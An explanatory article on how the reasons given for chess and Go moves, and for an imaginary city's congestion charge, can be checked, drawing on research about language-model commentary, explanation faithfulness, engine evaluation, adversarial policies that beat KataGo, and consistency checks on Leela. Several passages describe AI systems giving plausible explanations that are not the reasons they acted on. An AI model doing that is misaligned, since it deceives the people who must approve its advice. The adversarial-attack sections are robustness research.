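# Checking explanations in board games and in real-world plans

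## What does it mean to check the reason given for a move or a plan?

A person or computer program that recommends a course of action usually gives a reason for it. Checking that reason is separate from checking the recommendation. In board games such as chess and Go, checking the reason is often quick, because a doubter can play on from the position and see whether things turn out as promised. Most plans outside games cannot be tested this way, because they run once, over months or years, and nobody can go back to the start to try the alternative.

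In a puzzle from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*, White's queen captures a black knight in the middle of the board, and Black's queen captures White's queen. White then moves a knight to a square where it attacks the black king and queen together, which is called a fork. Black has to deal with the attack on the king, so White takes the queen on the next move and ends up a knight ahead. Chandler explains in the solution that the queen sacrifice is temporary, because the fork wins the queen back. His explanation is a claimed reason, meaning a statement of why a move or a plan is good.

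Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, used this puzzle to study whether written advice helps people and language models play well. For comparison with Chandler's solution, they had o3, a language model from OpenAI, write its own description of the winning line. The description recommended the same capture and included the fork, but it called the first move "grabbing the d-pawn". The piece on that square is a knight, which players usually count as worth about three pawns. The description also wrongly has White finishing a full queen ahead if Black defends the queen instead of trading it. If White takes a defended queen, Black takes back, and White is again ahead by a knight.

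Now suppose that a city council is considering a plan to charge cars for entering the centre. The city is imaginary, though several real ones have brought in such charges and measured what followed. An AI system has recommended the plan and given three claimed reasons: fewer cars will enter the centre, buses will run faster, and the shops will come to no harm. A councillor who has to vote on this might want to know any of four things:

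- whether the charge is a good choice, all things considered;
- whether the predicted consequences will follow;
- whether the stated reasons are what makes the charge a good choice;
- whether those are the reasons the system acted on when it recommended the charge.

These are easy to confuse because sound advice satisfies all of them at once. The chess move shows how advice can satisfy some of them but not others.

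### Whether the choice is good

The ground truth is the fact against which someone judges a claim. Someone can check whether a pawn stands on a certain square by looking at the board. Checking whether White is winning usually takes a playout, which means continuing the game from that position, along one or more lines of play, to see what happens. A playout does not require a strong player. In 1895 a Glasgow newspaper column called an ending with only four pieces a draw, on the grounds that Black could force stalemate if White promoted a pawn to a queen. That reason was true, but Fernando Saavedra, a priest and by all accounts a weak amateur, pointed out that White could win by promoting to a rook instead. The column published the correction a week later.

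Today most players would consult an engine, a program that chooses moves and scores positions. The best-known engines are Stockfish in chess and KataGo in Go. Both play far better than any human, though neither is perfect. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that chess engines are not formally optimal, but treat their evaluations as ground truth because they are accurate enough for the purpose. An engine used this way is an oracle, a source whose answers people accept as ground truth whether or not they are always right.

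The councillor has no oracle for the congestion charge, and what counts as "good" is less clear for a city than for a chess position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses Judith Thomson's case in which flipping a light switch at home will, by a freak coincidence, badly burn a neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but flipping it is fine given what anyone could know. Likewise, the council may adopt a charge on excellent evidence that then does badly because a recession starts the same year. Before the vote, the councillor can judge the plan only by what people know at the time. The two standards differ much less in chess, because nothing on the board is hidden.

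### Whether the consequences follow, and whether they matter

A stated reason usually contains several claims. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a comment that a queen move brought the queen to the centre, attacked a bishop and prepared to break through along an open column of the board. The queen had reached the centre, but it did not attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the column. The paper's proposed method marks a statement as correct only if every part of it is true, and also checks any link the statement asserts between the parts, such as one thing causing another. The councillor would have to check "buses will run faster because fewer cars enter" in the same way. Car numbers could fall and buses could speed up without one causing the other, for example if the city bought better buses in the same month.

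A move can be bad even when its stated consequences are true. If Chandler's position were otherwise unchanged but a black bishop guarded the square that White's knight needs for the fork, the queen would still capture a knight, as stated, but White would never get the queen back and the move would be a blunder. The opposite happened in the original position, where o3's description gave the right move but misstated one of its gains.

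A claim can also be true of a good choice but have nothing to do with why it is good. Somebody might defend the queen capture by saying that it brings the queen to the centre, which is true, but only until Black takes the queen on the next move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) addresses this problem by treating an explanation as a contrast, something that becomes true after the better move but not after the alternative. This contrast alone is still too weak. In one of the paper's examples, the statement "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the positions that followed the best move and false in those that followed a weaker one. Press and Golubev then took a good line of play and had the player with the advantage make a poor move later on. The advantage disappeared but the pawn was still on d6, so the pawn was not what made the first move good.

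The same question applies to the congestion charge. Suppose fewer cars enter the centre, but only because drivers now park just outside the boundary and fill the streets there. The prediction that fewer cars would enter was correct, but this doesn't show that the scheme is good, because a bad scheme could have the same result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers hold that only facts can do that. On that view, a player has no reason to try to capture a pawn that is not on the board. The four questions are therefore not fully independent, because a prediction that turns out false cannot be what makes the plan good. But a true reason for a plan can be outweighed by a stronger reason against it. Faster buses would be a real reason for the charge even if the damage to shops outweighed them,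 so a councillor who had confirmed the bus claim would not yet know how to vote.

Some evidence suggests that success on one question does not carry over to the next. Hebbar and colleagues scored chess commentary by language models separately for factual truth, for the verdict on the move, and for coverage of the ideas that expert annotators had picked out. Without chess tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong, and its detection of bad moves scored 12.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. With an engine and other tools, its error rate fell to 9.2% and its detection score rose to 97.6, but its coverage of the experts' ideas barely changed, from 44.6% to 44.0%. The researchers note that the better verdicts mostly reflect the model's use of the engine's evaluation. The coverage score also gives no credit for sound ideas that the annotators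 left out. Even so, a commentator that nearly always identifies bad moves but misses more than half of what experts consider important about them is still far from explaining the game. Other models did gain coverage from the tools.

### Whether the system acted on the reason

The remaining question is whether the reason given is the one that led the system to its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but a corrupt minister might introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reason that favours the act then differs from the reason that moved the person (the "motivating" reason), and evidence about obesity would not reveal the difference. Similarly, an AI system could recommend the congestion charge because its training favoured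 plans that raise revenue, but explain the recommendation in terms of buses.

Researchers on explainable AI call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually led the system to its choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If a program mistakes a knight for a pawn, captures it for that reason, and reports that it took the piece because it was a pawn, its explanation is faithful but false.

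Chandler's puzzle is the reverse case. His account of the fork correctly explains why the move is good, but it does not describe how Stockfish chooses its moves, which is by searching through continuations and comparing numerical scores. The o3 description is even further removed from how the move was found, because o3 was explaining lines that Stockfish had already worked out and the researchers had supplied.

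In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how language models' written reasoning relates to the moves they play in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid. They collected 9,696 passages of reasoning from 14 models and turned each into a tree of the moves and replies it considered. Then they compared rules for predicting the move the model went on to play. For every model they fitted, a rule that used the whole tree did worse than one that used only the board immediately after each candidate move. The shallow rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone on 512. These results suggest that the models mostly chose their moves without using the long sequences of moves and replies they had written out. Deleting selected paragraphs of the reasoning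 produced further evidence for this. The conclusion is inferred from fitted rules rather than from directly observing how the models work, and the study had to leave out proprietary models because they return only summaries of their reasoning.

We generally cannot see directly whether a stated reason is the real one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also doubt that a yes-or-no standard makes sense, because every explanation simplifies, and would prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

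### Why a reviewer leans on the explanation

A bad explanation does limited damage when the reviewer knows more than the adviser, because the reviewer can judge the advice directly. Human chess players have not had that advantage over engines for a long time. In a 2026 interview with the chess site Lichess, the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that a player who simply follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is already "60% of the way", though probably without many of the details. In a passage that Cui and colleagues quote from the same interview, he says that humans can no longer argue with engines. They can still disagree, he thinks, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". Even a player of his strength can dislike an engine's move without having an argument that he would expect to hold up against the engine's reply.

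AI systems now give advice in fields where they may be more capable than the person who has to approve it, and where no equivalent of a chess engine can check the advice afterwards. The reviewer must then rely heavily on the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Such explanations may make errors harder to notice and so encourage over-reliance, which is accepting a system's advice when it is wrong.

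Whether the councillor needs a faithful explanation depends on what can be checked independently. If the reasons for a recommendation can be shown to be true and sufficient, it hardly matters how the system came by them. A player can put Chandler's fork on a board and see that it works, even though Stockfish does not think in forks. The councillor cannot observe next year's takings in the shops, and has to rely on the analysis that supposedly supports the claim that the charge will not harm them. If that analysis played no part in the recommendation, the fact that the system recommended the charge is no evidence that the shops are safe. This difference helps reconcile two views held by Herrewijnen and colleagues. They suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how it reached its conclusion, but they also hold that nobody can safely act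 on an unfaithful explanation.

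## How is a reason for a chess or Go move checked?

Someone trying out Chandler's fork on a board checks only the replies that come to mind, but an engine can check the rest. It looks at the possible moves in a position, the opponent's answers, the replies to those answers, and so on. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and gives each position there a number for how good it is for White. It then works backwards, taking the highest number where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, since each side is expected to choose its best move. The resulting number for the original position is the engine's score, and the moves that lead to it are the main line. Stockfish 18 searches millions of positions a second this way, using a neural network to calculate the numbers.

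Chess engines traditionally score positions in centipawns, so +100 is roughly as good as being a pawn ahead. To check a recommended move, a reviewer compares the score after it with the score after the alternative. A reviewer who distrusts the main line can play a different reply for the opponent at any point and get a new score within seconds.

The difference between two scores can mislead. Lichess gives the example of a move that loses 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position but hardly matters when the game is already won or lost. The site therefore converts centipawns into a chance of winning:

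win chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A score of +100 converts to a winning chance of about 59%. A player who drops from 0 to −300 goes from 50% to 25%, while one who drops from +1000 to +700 only goes from 98% to 93%. According to Hebbar and colleagues, Lichess labels a move an inaccuracy if it lowers this percentage by more than 10 points, a mistake if by more than 20, and a blunder if by more than 30. These labels are fairly coarse. Losing a pawn's worth of advantage in a level position lowers the percentage by only nine points and so counts as a good move, although Hebbar and colleagues note that it can turn a draw into a loss.

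"Win chance" is also a slightly misleading name. The formula gives 50% for a score of zero, but on Stockfish's scale zero means that a draw is nearly certain, and +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning outright. The Lichess figure is better read as a player's expected share of the point, with a draw worth half. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a note from the developers of the chess engine Leela, makes the same point about Leela's earlier scores. The problem hardly arises in Go, because draws are rare. KataGo can also estimate the winning margin in points.

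### Turning a reason into a yes-or-no test

The methods described so far check the move, and for some reasons that is enough. If someone claims that a move forces checkmate in four, the engine's line shows whether it does. Press and Golubev left forced mates out of their study for this reason. But players more often say things like "my pieces are more active" or "his king is exposed". These reasons describe the kind of position that a move leads to, and an engine's score and list of moves don't show whether they are true.

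Press and Golubev test such a reason by turning it into a short computer program that answers yes or no for any position. They took 100 starting positions at random from master games. In each of them exactly one move kept a modest advantage, between +75 and +125 centipawns, and the alternative they compared it with was at least 75 centipawns worse. Stockfish then played on from both moves along several plausible lines, until neither king was in check and no piece was about to fall. For each starting position this produced three groups:

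- 12 good continuations, which follow the better move and keep its advantage;
- 12 bad continuations, which follow the weaker move;
- 8 near-copies of good continuations, in which the player with the advantage makes a poor move near the end and loses it.

The researchers show a language model four good positions and four bad ones, and ask it to propose a property that holds in the good ones and not in the bad ones. They then test the property on 24 new positions, of which eight are good, eight are bad and eight are near-copies. A near-copy differs from the good line it came from only in the last move by each side, and the model is never shown one. The property should hold in the good positions and not in the other two groups. The score is the lowest of the three groups' accuracies.

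The statement "Black has a pawn on d6" fits the good and bad continuations, but it stays true in a near-copy, so the program wrongly answers yes there. If this happens in all eight near-copies, the three accuracies are 100%, 100% and 0%. The score is the lowest of these, so it is zero, whereas the average would be 67%. Taking the lowest figure also rules out properties that are true of every position, such as "both sides have a king".

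The scores are hard to interpret as percentages. A program that ignored the board and tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, higher than any model's average in the chess tests. Real properties can score worse than coin tosses because the positions within a group are similar, so a property that is wrong about one near-copy is often wrong about all eight. A low average mostly reflects many zeros.

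When the researchers simply prompted eight language models for properties, the average score was 7.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the lowest score, 3.1%. One of its answers was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. GPT-5.5 proposed that White had bishops on c1 and g2. Both properties fitted the examples the models had seen, and both held in every near-copy. A few answers scored much higher. Opus 5 proposed that White had a pawn on the fifth rank or beyond while Black had no bishop or knight in White's half of the board, and this scored 87.5%.

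Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model build a stock of properties before it explains anything. The model proposes a property, and a program counts how often it holds in 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and in 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. "The player to move is ahead in material", for example, held in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. The program keeps a property if the gap is more than one percentage point and the property doesn't largely duplicate one already in the stock. After 100 rounds, the method explains a move by picking the properties from the stock that best fit the eight example positions.

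Scores rose for all eight models, to an average of 23.5%. Fable 5 gained the most, going from 3.1% to 29.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only four points, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain includes zero. The exact rule for picking from the stock seems to matter little. In a follow-up with four of the models, choosing at random among the properties that fitted the examples worked about as well, but ignoring the examples lowered scores sharply.

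A high score is useful only if it goes with a better explanation, and the paper has two kinds of evidence on whether it does. First, the researchers built very simple chess evaluators, each using ten properties from the stock. Evaluators made from higher-scoring properties agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

The second is a study in which 15 titled chess players saw pairs of explanations, without knowing which method had produced each, and chose the better one. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is consistent with no preference. The players often disagreed: when two of them judged the same pair, they made the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On questions where at least three-quarters of the players agreed,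 they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time, with a confidence interval that just excludes 50%. This is some support for the score, but these questions were selected by how much the players agreed.

The score also applies only to the program, not to the sentence readers see, which a language model writes afterwards. A script checks only the facts it can verify in that sentence, such as piece locations and material counts. The properties can be very broad. Of Fable 5's 20 properties, 19 combine several ideas, and one of them can hold because a pawn is weak, because a capture wins material or because the king is under attack. A property this broad may separate good positions from bad ones quite well without showing what is good about a particular position. The language model has to work that out from the part of the program that returned "yes".

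Press and Golubev also used their test on two earlier kinds of explanation, with Fable 5 as the writer. The first came from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), which extracts chess concepts from an engine's neural network and has a language model write commentary around them. It scored 5.1%. The second was the kind of written plan that Cui and colleagues produce from an engine's lines. It scored 2.4%, below even direct prompting. A plan tells a player what to do after each reply, which is hard to turn into a property of a position, and Cui and colleagues judge their plans by a different standard, so the low score doesn't show that the plans are useless.

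### Scoring a description by how well people play with it

One way to check an explanation of a chess move is to test whether it helps the reader play better. A person or a language model receives a chess puzzle with a description of the winning strategy and plays it out. The chess engine Stockfish scores the final position, and the Lichess formula converts that score into a win chance between 0 and 1. The description's benefit is this win chance minus the win chance that the same kind of player achieves without a description.

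The result depends on what the opponent does. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses. A player who moves second and follows a simple list of priorities (win if possible, block, take the centre, take a corner) draws against an opponent who starts in the centre, but can lose to one who starts in a corner. Someone who tested the list only against the centre opening would think it was sound. Similarly, a reason such as "this wins the queen back" may be true only if the opponent takes the bait. So the researchers also test several replies at each of the opponent's turns and continue with whichever the player handles worst.

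In the human study, 30 university students worked through 30 puzzles from Chandler's book. Each student got ten puzzles with no description, ten with Chandler's solution and ten with a description by o3, which had received Stockfish's lines. The students gave a move for every position that could come up if they played correctly and the opponent chose among three replies. The researchers could therefore score the same answers against either the engine's main reply only or the worst of the three. Perfect play scores 0.722 in both cases.

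| Description | One reply tested | Three replies tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 (±0.128) | 0.437 (±0.133) |
| Human-written | 0.573 (±0.121) | 0.531 (±0.125) |
| Machine-written | 0.604 (±0.130) | 0.513 (±0.124) |

The students did better with the machine-written descriptions when the test covered one reply, but better with Chandler's when it covered three. Cui and colleagues suggest that the machine-written descriptions convey the main line well but the variations less well. This is a little surprising, because o3 had the engine's answers to all three replies and often listed them, while Chandler usually wrote a sentence or two about the main idea. Perhaps students who understood the idea could work out the variations themselves, but Cui and colleagues did not test this.

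The evidence for the reversal is also not very strong, and the paper reports no significance test. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 30 students, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 0.03. The gaps between human-written and machine-written descriptions are 0.031 and 0.018, so either could easily be chance. Each student worked under all three conditions, so a comparison within students might be more precise, but the paper does not give one. The result with three replies has some support, because Chandler's descriptions came out ahead among weak, middling and stronger players alike. The advantage of any description over none is much better supported, at between two and five times the standard error.

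A more basic limitation of this kind of test is that it rewards good instructions whether or not the reasons in them are right. If an explanation says the queen should take "the d-pawn" when the piece there is actually a knight, a student will probably still capture on the correct square. In a separate experiment, o3 played 100 Lichess puzzles itself. Accurate names for the relevant ideas, such as "fork", in a sense gave the reason for the winning move, but with only these names o3 scored 0.611, about the same as with no help (0.622). With a written description that spelled out the moves, it scored 0.813.

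### The part of an explanation that no engine grades

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) splits an explanation into a recommended move, a line of play that supports it, and the prose around them. The researchers trained a small language model, Queen, to produce all three. Queen is connected to the neural network of the chess engine Leela and first learned to write explanations from examples by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It then went through seven rounds of training on its own improved analyses. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its candidate moves, and another language model combined the results into a new explanation. The researchers kept the new explanation only if the chess engine Stockfish rated its line at least as good as the line in the old explanation.

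Queen became very good at choosing moves. In games against eight engines, it reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the Lichess blitz rating of a typical grandmaster (2730) and far above GPT-5.6 Sol (2071). Its supporting lines were less reliable. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, Queen's first move was free of mistakes 97.1% of the time, but the whole line was free of them only 66.6% of the time. A mistake here means a loss of at least 10 percentage points of expected win rate. So in about three positions out of ten, Queen recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap, with 86.8% for the first move and 61.5% for the whole line.

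Stockfish can supply these figures because a line consists of moves, but it can't judge whether a knight really stands on an "outpost" or whether White's plan makes sense. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. Queen scored 2.76 on what they call conceptual coherence, which covers the correct use of chess ideas and the absence of invented ones. A 2 means that most of the ideas are false, and a 3 means that the explanation is generally right but has serious errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, the highest score of the five models. It may well deserve that score, but a model's grade for its own work is poor evidence. Queen scored 4.45 for fluency, so readers would get little warning of its errors from the style.

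The researchers think false ideas may have carried over from one round of training to the next. This seems likely, because checking with Stockfish could remove an explanation with a bad line but not one that described a good line falsely. However, they scored only the finished model's prose, so we don't know whether or how its quality changed over the seven rounds.

Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. This is evidence that Queen does not simply copy Leela's move and attach an explanation to it, but it is not evidence that the written analysis determined the choice, which Queen could have made in some other way.

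A language model's grade can be a poor substitute for an oracle. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier grader, from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, on 500 chess commentaries. Their own system, which uses chess tools, judged at least half of the checkable statements false in 264 of them. The earlier grader still gave 39.8% of those 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. The researchers' system missed 21% of the 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false, while the same grading model without tools missed 48%. Tools help only with claims they can check, and the system leaves purely strategic claims out of its accuracy score.

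A purely strategic claim may be right, and people may be able to learn it, even if nobody can grade the sentence that expresses it. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied this in 2025 with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. As Press and Golubev describe the work, they compared AlphaZero's internal activity along strong and weak lines of play and looked for features that distinguished them. They kept only features that another program could learn and that showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. To test whether people could learn these features too, they showed four grandmasters example positions for each one. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

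The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. But it does check an idea without depending on anyone's wording. If the idea had no content, studying examples of it should not help a grandmaster with new ones. The drawback for a reviewer is that the study tests whether an idea can be taught, not whether a given sentence about a given move is true. Two of the grandmasters could both improve and still describe what they had learned in different ways.

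### What exists for Go

There is less work on Go, but the basic check is the same: a reviewer can play the alternative and compare the two results with KataGo. Press and Golubev repeated their main experiment with 100 positions from expert Go games, using KataGo and points instead of Stockfish and centipawns. The better move had to lead by 7.5 to 12.5 points, and the alternative had to be at least 7.5 points worse. Direct prompting again produced properties tied to particular places on the board, such as three black stones on one fixed segment. The researchers' method raised the average score over the eight models from about 15% to about 28%, and Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%. The properties found with this method include some that Go players talk about, such as estimates of territory based on nearby stones and comparisons of how many stones each side has in groups close to capture.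 But the 15 titled players in the preference study were all chess players, so there is no comparable evidence on whether strong Go players find these explanations better.

Press and Golubev also examined the most famous computer move in Go, move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Press and Golubev compared it with KataGo's three preferred alternatives, playing eight moves on from each, and found three properties from their stock that held after move 37 but not after the others. The comparison is useful as an illustration, but it lacks the main experiment's controls. It used only one continuation per move and no near-copies, so a property could pass for the same reason that the pawn on d6 passed its first two tests.

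An older approach is to look for human ideas inside the engine. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) collected 10,000 Go games with written comments and examined whether terms from the comments, such as "cut" (a move that separates two groups of stones), matched internal activity in Go-playing networks. Many did, most clearly in the later layers. This suggests that the networks represent some concepts that Go players name, but it doesn't establish that a network chose any given move because of them.

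*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of Go commentary with a grading scheme, with 2,857 commented turns of Go, and also covers chess, two sports and a video game. Its method breaks a piece of analysis into single statements and the logical links between them, then checks each against the state of the game. Across all five games, an average of 24.6% of the statements and links by six AI models passed, compared with 78% for human commentators. On a sample of chess and Go turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 20.6% to 53.2% when it had more time to reason, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved.

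A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges whether the position supports each statement, without help from the Go engine KataGo. When people checked its judgments on the links, they agreed with 81% of them, so some of the 22% of human analysis that failed was probably correct. KataGo could settle some of the disagreements, because many comments on Go predict what will happen if a player ignores a threat, and the engine can play that out.

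## How are errors found when no stronger judge exists?

KataGo's verdict on a Go position is an estimate. An amateur's comment can be corrected by a professional, and a professional's can be corrected using KataGo, but nobody has a clearly stronger program to correct KataGo. The same is largely true of Stockfish in chess. Both programs still make mistakes, and researchers have found ways to expose some of them, including a few that a beginner would recognise.

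### What is known exactly

For chess positions with few pieces, an endgame tablebase replaces estimates with a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it backwards. It lists every checkmate, then every position from which a player can move into one, then every position where all of the opponent's moves lead to those, and continues until it finds no new wins. The remaining positions are draws. Saavedra's ending of 1895 has four pieces, so a tablebase would now reveal the newspaper's mistake at once.

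Complete tablebases exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free set, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man produced. Eight pieces are much harder because there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, nearly 100 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece set, covering positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. Lichess considers the full set "not on the horizon". Posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* in May 2026, de Man did not expect it before the end of 2030, but he had written a program that could in principle produce it on normal hardware.

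One position in the new tables comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. According to Lichess, about thirty years passed before anyone showed convincingly that a single bishop move would have drawn. The tablebase now confirms this with a simple lookup, but it does not contain a reason the move draws.

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so an engine's score is an estimate for most of the game, except when a search can follow a forced win or draw to the end. In Go, the exact results are for small boards and local problems. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) uses two proofs to establish the value of a board, which is Black's winning margin when both sides play perfectly. If the value is 3, one proof shows that Black wins even if White receives 2.5 extra points, and the other shows that White wins with 3.5. The margin is a whole number,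 so it must be 3. On the full board, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 problems in which a program proved whether a group of stones could escape capture. Such proofs are possible because most of the board has no effect on the group's survival.

An engine's results against other players may be a poor guide to how far it is from perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites an example from Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Once researchers had a database of perfect play, they found that the two top programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Before then, there was no stronger opponent to reveal the errors. These percentages don't carry over to chess or Go.

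### A weak strategy that beats KataGo

The rules of Go decide who has won a finished game, so no expert has to judge a program's moves to show that it went wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this to look for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They trained a second program, called an adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary wins by surrounding and capturing a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. KataGo does not detect the threat until it can no longer save the group.

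The original adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 steps. Wang and colleagues later trained a stronger adversary that could beat KataGo at up to ten million steps. The adversary is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

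Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, starting a small share of training games from positions that showed the encirclement. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further until it won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, at 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary, using a trick that involved no ring, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

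For the second repair, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which was trained after it, won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This should have removed the problem if the focus on small neighbourhoods had caused it, but the transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

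Defending against a fixed attack was therefore fairly easy, but none of the repairs held against an opponent that could adapt to them. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) later combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on a fixed set of 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result does not show how the network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

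KataGo itself moved to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but does not mention the encirclement. No one seems to have published a test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, the new design is not enough reason to assume that the weakness is gone.

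KataGo also lost a match to a human that summer, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as the Chinese outlet 观察者网 (2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. He had five hours for the deciding game, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning that game at the start. His win was remarkable against such an opponent, but it was consistent with the estimate and so does not expose an error in it.

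### Comparing a program's answers with each other

A lost game proves that a program made a mistake somewhere, but not where. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test single judgments by checking whether the answers to related questions are consistent, which works even when nobody knows any of the right answers. For example, a team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning the cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the groups.

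In general, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the questions and f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on the program's answers. The tester needs two relations, P and Q, such that whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between the true answers. A consistent program satisfies

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for every set of questions. In the World Cup example, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". If P holds and the program's answers violate Q, they cannot all be true, because the true answers satisfy Q. At least one of them is wrong. The check does not show which one, and they may all be wrong.

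A single violation proves a program inconsistent, but proving it consistent would require checking every possible set of questions, which is usually not feasible.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela, using a version that examined 400 positions per evaluation and was already superhuman:

- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
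- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that Leela considers best should leave the evaluation about the same, since the evaluation already assumes best play.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should change nothing.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap positions and the turn to move, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.

They tested the first rule on 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover, and the other rules on 400,000 positions from the middle of master games. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of a point in the expected result. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

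| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The evaluation can reasonably shift after a recommended move, because the game is slightly closer to its end and there is a little less uncertainty, so small differences are not always errors. Large differences are rare, but turning the board changed the expected result by more than a quarter of a point in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%).

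In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. The inconsistency alone does not show which number was wrong, but playing out the moves does in this case, because the rook move lets White force checkmate. The researchers used the consistency check to find where to look, and then only had to follow the moves.

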